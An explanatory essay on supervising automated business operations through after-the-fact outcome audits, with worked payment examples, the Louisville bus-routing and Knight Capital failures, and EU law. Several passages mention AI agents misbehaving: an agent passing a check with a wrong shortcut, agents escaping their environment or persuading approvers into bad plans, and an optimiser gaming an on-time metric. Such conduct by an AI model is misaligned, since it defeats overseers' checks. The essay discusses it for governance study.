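# Supervising AI systems that run operations by auditing their results

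## What it means to supervise an automated operation by its results

Companies and public bodies let software make many routine decisions without anyone approving each one: which van carries which parcel, who works the Saturday shift, which invoices to pay tonight. Some of this software follows fixed rules and some relies on statistical models. More recently, organisations have also begun to use AI agents, which take a goal, plan the steps towards it and carry them out through other programs. The managers responsible for the work cannot look at every decision, so they check some of them afterwards, see how those turned out, and change the system or what they allow it to do.

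An *operational decision* here is a routine decision that takes effect when the system makes it, such as choosing a route, assigning a shift or making a payment. A forecast that a planner reads before writing the roster does not qualify, because it has no effect until the planner acts. An *outcome audit* checks afterwards whether a system's decisions turned out right.

A common reason to supervise an operation by its results is that it makes too many decisions for people to check each one. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, issued in 2020 by Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, describes how the ride-hailing company Grab had to match drivers with passengers more than 5,000 times a minute. At ten seconds per match, checking them all would take more than 800 people working at once. Grab also judged that a poor match does little or no harm to life. It let the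 matching run without anyone reviewing individual trips, and continuously reviewed the model as a whole.

### Approving, watching, limiting and auditing

Under *prior approval*, a person must accept a decision before it takes effect. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare this person to a gate because the process produces no decision without them, and say that a mandatory sign-off remains a gate however routine it becomes. Under *real-time monitoring*, a person watches the system work and can interrupt it, but decisions go ahead if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux call this a switch. An organisation can also set limits in advance, such as a maximum amount per payment or a list of approved suppliers, and let the system act freely within them. An outcome audit takes place after the system's decisions have been carried out, for example after a van has driven its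 route.

An outcome audit therefore cannot prevent the error it finds. Baum and Laux say that such reviews improve later decisions, because the reviewer changes a setting or has the model retrained. This is a little too narrow for operations, since a company can often also remedy the original error by asking a supplier for a refund or sending a second van. But some effects cannot be reversed, such as a worker losing a Saturday because the system rostered them by mistake.

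Baum and Laux distinguish an audit from other kinds of supervision by whether a person can step in before the decision takes effect, not by how much time has passed. Suppose accounts staff review the night's payments at eight in the morning. If the bank releases the money only after they sign, they are giving prior approval. If the money leaves at nine unless somebody objects, they are monitoring, even though they have an hour to act. If the money left at midnight, the same review is an outcome audit.

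One operation can mix all of these. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, chooses a route that a person can override, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. People can still adjust the sensitivity of the braking beforehand. So it is usually more useful to classify each kind of decision than a whole system, such as a car or a payment system.

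### Results and the record behind them

A good result does not prove that the system worked properly. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory computes the averages for each fly and then averages across the group, but the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers noticed the error only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer, which the lead researcher called "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

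Similarly, an accounts department's system might copy last month's amount instead of reading the new invoice. Its payments would be correct until a supplier changed its price, and until then an auditor who compared only the payment with the debt would find no error. To catch the fault earlier, the auditor needs the *execution record*, the stored log of what the system read, decided and did (engineers often call it a trace).

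Records take time to read, though. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents, on a question about which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer it, and retracing their steps would have meant reading 7,230 words. Passi and Singh conclude that checking outputs can be the shallowest form of oversight for agents, because it doesn't examine the procedure and may reveal failures only after they happen. They think real-time monitoring is difficult too, because the person watching has to make sense of the same mass of information while the agent is still acting.

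### In, on and over the loop

Much writing on the subject sorts these arrangements by where a person stands in relation to "the loop". *Humanwashing* (2026) links the phrase to the work of the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who drew machines as control loops in which a sensor feeds a controller, the controller drives a motor or other actuator, and the sensor detects the effect. A person is in the loop when that path runs through them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) distinguishes three traditions that the term has since come to combine. In aviation, the person's role was to prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it was to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning, it was to supply corrections the model could learn from.

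"In the loop" now usually means that a person must act before a decision takes effect, and "on the loop" that a person supervises and may step in. "Over the loop" has no settled meaning. The PDPC treats it as another name for "on the loop", while *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) uses it only for people who set objectives and review overall performance.

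The labels "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" fit outcome audits badly. The PDPC puts Grab's trip matching "out of the loop", even though Grab reviews the model continuously, because the label covers only how individual decisions are carried out. Baum and Laux would count a weekly audit of the same system as a form of "on the loop". *Humanwashing* objects more bluntly that placing a human in, on or next to the loop does little to show who controls what. That seems right, at least for audits, and the plainer names (prior approval, real-time monitoring, limits set in advance, outcome audit) avoid this problem.

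### Where the practice comes from

The idea of judging many items from a few comes from factories. In the 1920s engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, among them Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, worked out how many parts an inspector has to test to judge a whole lot. Testing every part was expensive, and some tests destroy the part. The inspector draws a sample, counts the defective pieces, and rejects the lot if the count exceeds a number fixed beforehand. The lot often waits for this decision, which makes the method closer to prior approval of a batch than to an outcome audit, but both use a sample to draw conclusions about the rest.

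Financial auditing is the model for checking an operation after the work is done. An auditor compares a selection of a company's past transactions with invoices, contracts and bank statements, then forms an opinion on the accounts as a whole. Auditors also test the company's own controls, and they are supposed to be independent of the people who made the entries.

The third source is the study of supervisory control, which Sheridan and others developed from the 1960s onwards. It concerns people who direct a machine through a computer, setting goals and watching progress instead of steering by hand. Researchers in this field produced a scale of levels of automation, and Baum and Laux draw attention to the step from level 5 to level 6. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time.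 Although this is only one step on the scale, it reverses the effect of silence, which stops the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6.

US bank regulation includes a practice similar to the outcome audit. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their older guidance on the quantitative models that banks use. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, defines *outcomes analysis* as work that "compares model outputs to corresponding real-world outcomes" to assess the model's performance relative to its objectives and business use. If a model predicts that 3% of borrowers will default and 5% do, outcomes analysis shows the gap. If such gaps stay above thresholds the bank has set, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. An outcome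 audit of payments applies the same comparison to single decisions by checking whether the company owed the money.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI, which it describes as novel and rapidly changing. The definition of "model" also excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. SR 26-2 therefore covers neither an AI agent that pays a bank's suppliers nor a conventional rule-based payment program, and the regulators leave the choice of controls for both to the bank's own risk management. The guidance is not an enforceable standard, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act on legal violations or unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

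### The move away from approving each step

The clearest measurements of people ceasing to approve an AI's actions in advance come from software development. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by the AI company Anthropic in February 2026, analysed the use of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

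Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among new users, who had around 10 sessions, to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which would be a move from prior approval to real-time monitoring. The two figures don't measure whether users also audited more of the finished work.

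There are other reasons to treat these numbers with care. New users started with manual approval by default, so part of the rise may reflect people configuring the product to their taste. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and people who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from the rest at the start. The February figures also describe users who started from manual approval, which is no longer the default for new users on Anthropic's individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from August new sessions on those plans send each action through an automated check, which blocks any it classes as dangerous. Users had been approving 97% of the permission prompts, which Anthropic took as a sign that many were clicking without reading.

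The measurements show that people step in to approve an agent's actions less often as they gain experience with it, but in a field, coding, where mistakes are comparatively easy to find. This is weak evidence that a finance department could safely do the same. Anthropic points out that people can run code to see whether it works and review it before release, whereas checking an agent's output in finance may take significant effort. A programmer who finds a bad change before release can usually undo it, but a wrong payment is already in somebody's bank account, and a van that took a bad route has already burned the fuel. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's wider sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percentage points.

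Other work offers examples of after-the-fact review but few figures. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) reports a three-month study in which tutors read the logs of students' conversations with an AI system and gave structured feedback on its answers.

In payments, the evidence is mostly what executives expect. PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval*, a trade publication's summary of interviews from October 2026, reports that the executives expect software to take over routine approvals while employees keep the exceptions and unusual risks. They say an organisation that removes a manual approval is still responsible for the result. In PYMNTS's *Tungsten Automation Says Scale Will Keep Humans in the Payment Loop*, one of the four, Emily Nash-Walker of Tungsten Automation, gives large amounts and unusual geographies as reasons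 for human review. She also expects agents to replace rigid rules engines, provided that people can audit and trace what the agents do. PYMNTS's *Payments Leaders Say What Changed Their Minds in 2026* (2026) reports that Madhu Nadig, an executive at the compliance company Flagright, reconsidered the value of human approval for every routine compliance alert.

These people have products to sell. Tungsten Automation launched a product in October 2026 that creates, executes and reconciles payment runs, and two of the other companies in the October interviews, i2c and Paymentology, sell payment platforms. Their customers may have automated less than the interviews imply. PYMNTS's *B2B Payments 2026* (2026), itself an advertisement for an event, reports that nearly three-quarters of businesses have not yet automated supplier payments.

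### A running example: 20,000 supplier payments

The example from here on is an invented company whose AI system reads invoices, compares them with orders and delivery notes, and makes 20,000 supplier payments a month without prior approval. Each month staff pick 400 of those payments at random and check whether the company owed that sum to that supplier and had not already paid it. Every payment has the same 1-in-50 chance of selection. This is a *random audit*, a check that picks cases by chance with a known probability, and it lets staff estimate the *error rate*, the share of payments that were wrong. Management has set the *error limit*, the highest error rate it will accept, at 2%.

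An error limit of 2% allows 400 wrong payments in a month of 20,000. The staff also audit 400 payments, but the two numbers match only by coincidence. The company could audit 1,000 payments and keep the same error limit.

Auditing a sample takes far less labour than checking every payment. If each check took 15 minutes, auditing 400 payments a month would take 100 hours, less than one full-time job. Checking all 20,000 would take 5,000 hours, or about thirty full-time jobs.

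Suppose the staff find 8 wrong payments among the 400, or 2% of the sample. Each audited payment stands for 50, so the best estimate for the month is 400 wrong payments, exactly at the limit. The true figure may be higher or lower by chance, by an amount that depends on the sample size, and it will tend to be higher if inattentive reviewers pass some wrong payments as right. The staff can correct the 8 errors they found. If the estimate is right, another 392 wrong payments are still in suppliers' accounts, and the managers have to decide whether to search for them and whether the system should keep paying invoices in the meantime.

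## Deciding which decisions can run without prior approval

The company in the example can ask suppliers to return money it did not owe them, so it can tolerate finding some errors late. Many decisions are harder to correct after a delay. Before letting any kind of decision run without prior approval, a manager should ask whether the organisation can reverse it, whether and how soon an error will show, and how much the organisation could lose by then.

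Whether a decision can be reversed usually depends on timing. A manager can easily change Saturday's roster on Thursday, but not on Sunday. A long-standing supplier will probably refund a duplicate payment months later, whereas someone who sent a false invoice may withdraw the money the same day. An outcome audit helps to reverse an error only if it happens early enough.

Whether an error comes to light depends partly on who suffers from it. An underpaid supplier will complain, but an overpaid one may keep quiet, so an absence of complaints is poor evidence that the company isn't overpaying. A driver whose route leads to a closed bridge will phone the depot within minutes, but won't phone about a route that takes ten minutes longer than necessary.

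### Working out the exposure

A manager can combine these answers into a rough estimate of the exposure, the loss that builds up before anyone finds a fault:

exposure = decisions per hour × error rate × cost per error × hours until detection

The cost per error is what the organisation still loses after trying to correct the error. Suppose the payment system handles 20,000 payments a month over 20 ten-hour days, or 100 an hour, and each wrong payment costs $500 on average after refunds. At an error rate of 2%, the errors made over those 200 hours cost 100 × 0.02 × $500 × 200, or $200,000.

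Calculating the loss for a bad month is more useful. If a software update breaks the matching of invoices to orders and the error rate jumps to 30%, the company loses $15,000 an hour. The total loss is $150,000 if staff find the fault at the end of the first day, and $3 million if they find it at the end of the month.

A delivery firm's routing system might plan 40 routes an hour. If 5% are bad, each bad route wastes $30 in fuel and overtime, and drivers report problems within two hours, the firm could lose 40 × 0.05 × $30 × 2, or $120, before it learns of the problem. Even if every route were bad, it would lose only $2,400. Approving each route would probably cost more than the errors. This reasoning would not apply to ambulances, because a bad route can lead to a patient's death.

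The formula can mislead in several ways. Losses continue until someone stops the system, so the last term should cover the time until then, not just until someone notices the error. An average cost also hides rare, very large errors, such as an irrecoverable $2 million payment that costs as much as 4,000 typical errors. The cost of each error can also rise with the number of errors. For example, a depot can send a second van to rescue one bad route, but it can't rescue forty routes at once.

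### Controls for errors that an audit would find too late

When an organisation cannot bear the exposure, it needs controls that work before or during the decision. The simplest is a spending cap. Suppose an AI system normally pays out $2 million a day and stops when it reaches a cap of $2.5 million. If a fault made it pay every invoice twice, it would reach the cap after paying $1.25 million in duplicates. The cap would not catch payments of the right size to the wrong suppliers, because the daily total would be normal. Limits per supplier would catch some of those.

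Restricting permissions prevents whole kinds of error. The payment system might be allowed to pay only suppliers on a list it cannot edit, with no access to their bank details. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, distinguish what an agent can technically reach from what the company has authorised it to do. According to a summary of their argument, they recommend backing written instructions with technical barriers. An agent with a login for the whole accounting system can change a supplier's bank details even if its instructions mention only invoices.

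The company can also keep prior approval for the largest payments. If 3% of payments exceed $20,000, staff would have to approve 600 a month, which would take 150 hours at 15 minutes each. The threshold should apply to the total paid to a supplier over some period, because otherwise two payments of $15,000 would avoid approval.

In a parallel trial, the new system reads real invoices and records what it would have paid, while the existing process still makes the payments. Staff then examine the differences. This puts no money at risk, but the two may agree only because they share an error. Some problems also appear only in real use, such as traffic and slow-boarding children on a new bus route.

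In a staged launch, the system acts for real on a small share of the work, and the organisation can increase that share as evidence accumulates. One per cent of the example company's payments would be 200 a month. A trial of that size limits the damage from a common fault, but a fault that affects one payment in 1,000 has about an 82% chance of not appearing in the first month. A small trial may also miss faults that depend on scale, such as one late bus delaying the next school's pupils.

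### The Louisville school buses

On 9 August 2023, Jefferson County Public Schools in Louisville, Kentucky, began its school year with new bus routes, new start times and new rules about which schools children could attend. Some children were never picked up that morning, and others did not get home until nearly 10 p.m. (Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner, 2023, *The tech company touting its MIT connection that stranded Kentucky school kids*). The district closed its schools, and students missed more than a week of school.

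The district was short of drivers and had hired a company called AlphaRoute to design routes that needed fewer buses. Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, an outside audit the district later commissioned, found that it had given up an obvious safeguard. In March 2022 the district had planned to change start times at a few schools that August, but it decided instead to launch everything together a year later.

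The district also left its transportation department out of most of the planning. The updates it received from AlphaRoute listed start times and the number of buses on the road, but not how long each bus would take or how many students faced longer rides. According to Prismatic Services, the final routes arrived on 17 July, 23 days before school opened. Staff said they had no time to check every route.

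Some of the planning assumptions were optimistic. When asked how many seconds a bus needs at each stop, the district answered "60?", and AlphaRoute noted 30. The allowance for each child getting on or off fell from 10 seconds to 5. On a run with 15 stops and 60 children, those two changes would take 12.5 minutes out of the timetable. Most drivers had to complete three runs each morning, so a delay on one run carried over to the next. Several days before opening, district leaders had a report listing more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late.

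On 9 August, 68% of the buses with recorded arrival times reached school after the morning bell. In the afternoon, 16% arrived more than 45 minutes after dismissal. Prismatic Services warned that some of these records may be wrong, because several depots are close to schools. Even so, people discovered the failure within hours, without an audit. Fixing it took over a week, which was too late to help children who had already spent the evening on a bus.

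AlphaRoute blamed some 5,000 stops that the district had added without properly adjusting the timetable. The superintendent, Marty Pollio, agreed that staff had not allowed enough extra time, and took responsibility for the failure. Prismatic Services replied that many of the added stops repaired gaps in AlphaRoute's plan, which had largely left out two schools and had no stops for about 1,500 students entitled to stay at their old schools. Its estimates for six kinds of repair add up to 5,018, close to AlphaRoute's figure. But neither the company nor the district could say how many stops staff had added for each reason, so the estimates are weaker evidence than a count would be.

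AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, told LPM News that the finding about the two schools was "100% untrue" and that fewer than 100 students lacked a morning or afternoon stop. He said that the company had delivered a complete plan in early May, and that the district then asked for another with new student data, which it did not send until mid-June. Emails obtained by LPM News show that the district sent data on 13 June and that the final plans were ready on 7 July.

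Hanlon called Prismatic Services a competitor with a reason to make AlphaRoute look bad. Prismatic's founder, Tatia Prieto, answered that the firm doesn't sell algorithms or routing software and had disclosed its routing work for a Maryland district. Hanlon's objection is partly fair, because Prismatic does advise districts on routes, and several Louisville board members wanted its help with the next year's routes. But whoever is right about the stops, the first stage was cancelled and the transportation department was excluded.

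It is also doubtful that this was an AI failure. Loller and colleagues report that AlphaRoute had advertised its machine-learning technology, but in WHAS11's *AlphaRoute, the consulting company JCPS used, says it did not use AI*, the company denies using AI for any bus routes. The same controls would have helped either way, because the district used a computer-generated plan before its staff had time to check it.

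AlphaRoute's routes had already caused problems in Ohio. Loller and colleagues found that Columbus began using them in autumn 2022 under a three-year, $1.6 million contract, could not adjust them quickly, and went back to its previous software during the school year. Cincinnati, which hired the company in April 2022, was dissatisfied with the results and had to redo the routes and inspect each stop in person.

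### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had minutes to find its problem, whereas Louisville had weeks. The figures for Knight come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which the company accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router was an automated program that split customers' orders into smaller ones to send to the market. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's servers for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started on 1 August, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched the old code on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the function the old code used to detect when an order was complete, and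 had not retested the old code afterwards.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth kept sending orders after the market had filled them. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

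That comes to roughly $115 per trade, or $10 million a minute. Even an audit later that morning would have been far too late.

Knight had some of the right controls, but as built, they could not stop the router. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but nothing automatically linked that limit to the system that sent orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening bell, but the monitoring screen did not display the limits, raised no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also did not automatically compare the orders entering the router with those leaving it, a check that would have quickly exposed the mismatch. It had installed the code in stages, but nobody checked that every server had received it.

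Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the router and the old code. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once the trouble started, staff had no written procedure for disconnecting the router. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run the old code too and multiplied the errors.

In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after leaving test data in a trading system. It fixed that fault but did not check whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty for the 2012 failures (SEC, 2013).

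### Whether an AI agent is like an employee

The Understanding AI newsletter essay *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues that organisations already know how to supervise agents because they supervise people. Like agents, employees may pursue their own aims at the employer's expense, and companies manage this with limited access, reviews and gradual releases. Some of these methods may work better on agents. An employee needs broad access because the work varies from day to day, but a company can start a fresh copy of an agent for each task and give it only the files it needs.

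The essay also argues that competition won't force companies to abandon human review, because building a factory takes months and another week on the blueprints adds little delay. That is a good argument for large projects, but it doesn't apply to supplier payments, where checking each one would take far longer than making it. A reader commented below the essay that closing off an agent's computing environment works only if the agent cannot break out, and that human approval works only if the agent cannot talk the approver into a bad plan.

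For routine operations, a more immediate difference is that copies of one system tend to make the same error. If one of thirty clerks misreads a new invoice format, the mistake affects about 670 of the month's 20,000 payments. Thirty copies of the same agent may all misread it, just as Knight's working servers repeated the eighth server's fault once they ran the same code.

The average error rate can hide this difference. Suppose people make independent mistakes in 2% of payments. The company will then have about 400 wrong payments every month, rarely more than 440. Now suppose a system makes no mistakes at all, except for a 2% chance each month of a fault that spoils every payment. That also averages 400 a month, but in the form of 49 clean months for every month with 20,000 errors. Audits during the clean months would find nothing, and would say little about the fault to come. (Shared errors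 do have an advantage: once staff understand the cause, a single correction fixes every copy.)

The threat of an audit may also affect people and software differently. If each payment has a 1-in-50 chance of being checked, a clerk who diverts 35 payments has about a 51% chance of having at least one audited. Fear of dismissal or prosecution can deter the clerk from trying, but those penalties don't apply to an invoice-matching program. An AI agent might behave more carefully if its instructions mention audits, but managers would have to test that before relying on it. The remedies that Chandrasekhar and colleagues propose, such as restricting, retraining or suspending an agent, can prevent further errors even if they don't deter the first one.

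GRC Report prefers to treat an agent built on a vendor's model as third-party software, with checks on the supplier, contract terms on liability and service, and continued monitoring. This seems a better basis for assigning responsibility than comparing the agent to an employee, because a vendor can respond to a financial penalty. The employee comparison is still useful for deciding what access an agent should have.

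### What EU law requires for decisions about people

The law may require human involvement in a decision even if it costs the organisation little and is reversible. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR*) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

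Even when the exception for contracts or consent applies, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision, according to the paragraph quoted in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. A random audit doesn't meet this duty because it may miss the case of the person who objects. The European Commission had proposed restructuring Article 22, but *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, found that a draft under discussion among the member states appeared to drop the change.

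The current text of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. The Act does not generally require people to approve each decision in advance, but an outcome audit alone would not be enough, because it gives nobody the means to intervene while the system runs.

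Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before putting a high-risk system into service, as Benefits Canada reports.

Whether a scheduling system is high-risk depends largely on what it bases its decisions on. The European Commission's draft examples of high-risk systems include a program that assigns shifts according to punctuality, refused offers and customer ratings, and one that sets ride-hailing drivers' pay. They exclude a system that tracks parcels and reports deviations to an employee. By the same reasoning, software that gives the best routes to the fastest drivers would probably be high-risk, but software that chooses the shortest route for a van probably would not.

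The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, insurance pricing, and systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential benefits, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026). Ordinary supplier payments are not on the list. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. But adding a human reviewer is not enough to take an employer's system out of that class, according to Addleshaw Goddard's account of the draft guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

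These AI Act duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and credit assessment, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products already under EU safety legislation, such as lifts and vehicles, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Article 22 of the data protection regulation already applies, so an employer whose software cuts someone's shifts or pay may have to provide human intervention now.

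## Choosing and measuring the results that count

Once an organisation lets a system act without approval, it has to decide which results would show that the system is working. Output is usually easiest to measure, such as whether the system produced a complete roster by Friday, but a complete roster can still leave a shop short of staff. The immediate result is whether people worked the shifts, and later results include overtime, sick leave and resignations.

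Suppose a supermarket's scheduling system fills all 500 shifts in a month, and staff work 490 of them. The system achieves this high coverage of 98% by repeatedly giving the same reliable people a late evening shift followed by an early morning one. Overtime rises from 200 hours to 320, and over the next three months six people resign instead of the usual two. The resignations may cost more than the ten missed shifts, but they are harder to attribute to the system, because a competitor may have opened nearby.

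It therefore makes sense to measure results at more than one stage. Staff can trace a missed shift to a particular roster within a day, but a resignation reflects months of rosters and many other factors.

### Measures for routes, rosters and payments

| Operation | Result to measure | Who bears an error | When the error usually shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Deliveries within the promised window | Customer | Same day |
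| Routing | Hours and distance driven, compared with the plan | Company, and drivers who finish late | End of the shift |
| Routing | Missed breaks and speeding | Drivers and other road users | Weeks later, or never |
| Scheduling | Shifts covered by qualified staff | Customers and colleagues on the shift | During the shift |
| Scheduling | Overtime and changes at short notice | Employer and workers | End of the pay period |
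| Scheduling | Resignations | Employer and remaining staff | Months later |
| Payments | Overpayments and duplicates | Company | When an auditor or supplier notices, or never |
| Payments | Late payments | Supplier | Days after the due date |
| Payments | Legitimate payments blocked | Supplier | When the supplier complains or somebody investigates |

Errors that harm outsiders are easy to miss because they don't appear as a cost in the company's accounts. A late payment even improves the company's bank balance for a few days. The company therefore has to look for such errors, for example by comparing every payment date with the due date instead of waiting for reminders.

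The exact definition of a measure matters too. If a firm takes on 1,000 parcels, delivers 930 on time and 50 late, and fails to deliver 20, its on-time rate is 93% of all parcels but almost 95% of those delivered. A routing system could improve the second figure by leaving more of the difficult parcels undelivered.

### Comparing a result with the alternative

Suppose a delivery company switches on a new routing system at half of its depots at the start of November. On-time delivery at those depots falls from 95% in October to 91%. This looks like a failure, but November was stormy, and at the depots without the system the rate fell from 95% to 88%. The company can estimate the system's effect by subtracting one change from the other:

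(91 − 95) − (88 − 95) = +3 percentage points

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the system, both groups of depots would have lost the same seven points. If the storms mostly hit the coast, and most of the depots without the system are there, the comparison makes the system look better than it is. Managers can check whether the two groups' results moved together in earlier storms, but that would not prove they would have done so this time without the system.

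Choosing the comparison group by chance is safer. The payments company could draw 5% of its suppliers at random as a held-out group and keep sending their invoices through the old process. It should draw suppliers rather than single invoices, because a duplicate payment involves two invoices, and if each process handled one, it would be unclear which process was at fault. The drawbacks are that the company must keep the old process working and that suppliers in the held-out group get worse service if the new system is better.

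Splitting the work is harder when the two halves affect each other. If the system plans half of a depot's routes and takes the easiest parcels, the routes planned by hand will look worse. The depot can instead switch between the two methods by time block, which researchers call a switchback experiment. It might divide each day into two five-hour blocks and toss a coin before each one to decide whether the system or the human planners do the routing. After 30 working days it would have 60 blocks to compare.

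With 60 blocks of 200 deliveries each, the experiment covers 12,000 deliveries, but the number of independent observations is closer to 60 than to 12,000 because deliveries in the same block share traffic and weather. Effects can also carry over from one block to the next. Vans that the system sent to the far side of the city at noon will still be there when the human planners take over, so the depot might ignore the first hour of each block. For rosters, the blocks would have to last weeks, and even then a resignation could not be attributed to any one block.

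Managers also have to decide what to compare an agent's results with. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five AI agents on running a network of vending machines where each restocking visit costs money. Four of the five did worse than a program that followed fixed inventory rules. Even if one of those four made a profit, the owner would have done better with the simpler program.

### When a decision hides its own result

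The payments company's system also blocks payments it considers suspicious. If it blocks 300 in a month and staff know of no errors among them, that may only be because nobody has checked. When the system makes a payment, an auditor can check whether the company owed the money. When it blocks one, the invoice stays unpaid, and nobody can tell whether it came from a fraudster or an honest supplier without investigating. This is called *selective observation*, which means that the decision determines which results anyone can see.

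Staff now pick 30 of the 300 blocked payments at random, call the suppliers and check the paperwork. They find that 12 of the 30, or 40%, were legitimate, which implies that about 120 payments were wrongly blocked that month. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 170.

The company's monthly audit would never have found these errors, because it draws its 400 cases only from payments the system made. If that audit estimates 400 wrong payments among 20,000, adding the 120 wrongful blocks gives 520 errors among 20,300 decisions, or about 2.6%, which is over the company's 2% limit. Reporting the two rates separately is still better, because a duplicate payment costs the company money and a wrongful block mostly hurts the supplier.

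Staff cannot rely on complaints either. If 20 suppliers complain about a blocked payment and 19 of them turn out to be honest, staff still know little about the other 280 whose payments were blocked. Fraudsters have good reason to stay quiet, and a small supplier may not know whom to call.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies the same difficulty in bail decisions. If a judge detains a defendant, the court never learns whether that person would have failed to appear. Detained defendants might have behaved differently from released ones with similar files, because the judge may have noticed something in court that the files don't contain.

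Their solution relies on some judges being more lenient than others. A company could apply roughly the same method to payments. Suppose it assigns invoices to clerks at random, and the most lenient clerk pays 95% of those received while a stricter clerk pays 85%. The company knows how nearly all of the lenient clerk's invoices turned out. It can have the system rank that clerk's paid invoices by risk and set aside the riskiest until 85% of all the invoices the clerk received remain. It can then compare the errors among those with the stricter clerk's. The comparison fails if the clerks handle different kinds of invoice, and it cannot test a policy more lenient than the most lenient clerk's.

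Investigating a random sample of blocked payments is simpler than running an experiment, when it is possible. Investigation usually doesn't work for routes, because it can't show exactly how long the other road would have taken. A company that wants to know has to try both roads, for example with a switchback experiment.

### Why the unmeasured part of a job suffers

A measure can also change what it measures. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained one reason in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They described a worker with two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. For example, a school can test what a teacher's pupils have learned, but not how curious they have become.

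In a simple version of the model, the worker spends effort *t*₁ on the measured task and *t*₂ on the other. The employer pays a bonus *b* for each unit of measured effort, and the cost *C* to the worker depends only on the total effort. Leaving aside the fixed wage, the worker's gain is:

*b* × *t*₁ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do some work even without a bonus. Without one, the worker doesn't mind how that effort is divided and can follow the employer's wishes. With any bonus for the measured task, the worker earns more by moving an hour to it from the unmeasured task, with no extra effort, and so moves every hour. If the business is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, the best bonus is zero, even though the employer could measure the measured one perfectly well.

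This extreme result holds only if an hour of either task is equally tiring. Real people get bored, or take pride in work that nobody measures, so they would usually shift only some of their effort.

An optimising system has to divide limited resources, such as drivers' time. Suppose a company scores its routing system only on the share of parcels that arrive on time. Once a parcel has missed its window, delivering it an hour late scores the same as delivering it tomorrow. The best way to raise the score is to send the van to parcels that can still arrive on time and leave the late one for last. The score creates this incentive even if no one intends it, and counting the hours of delay as well would largely remove it.

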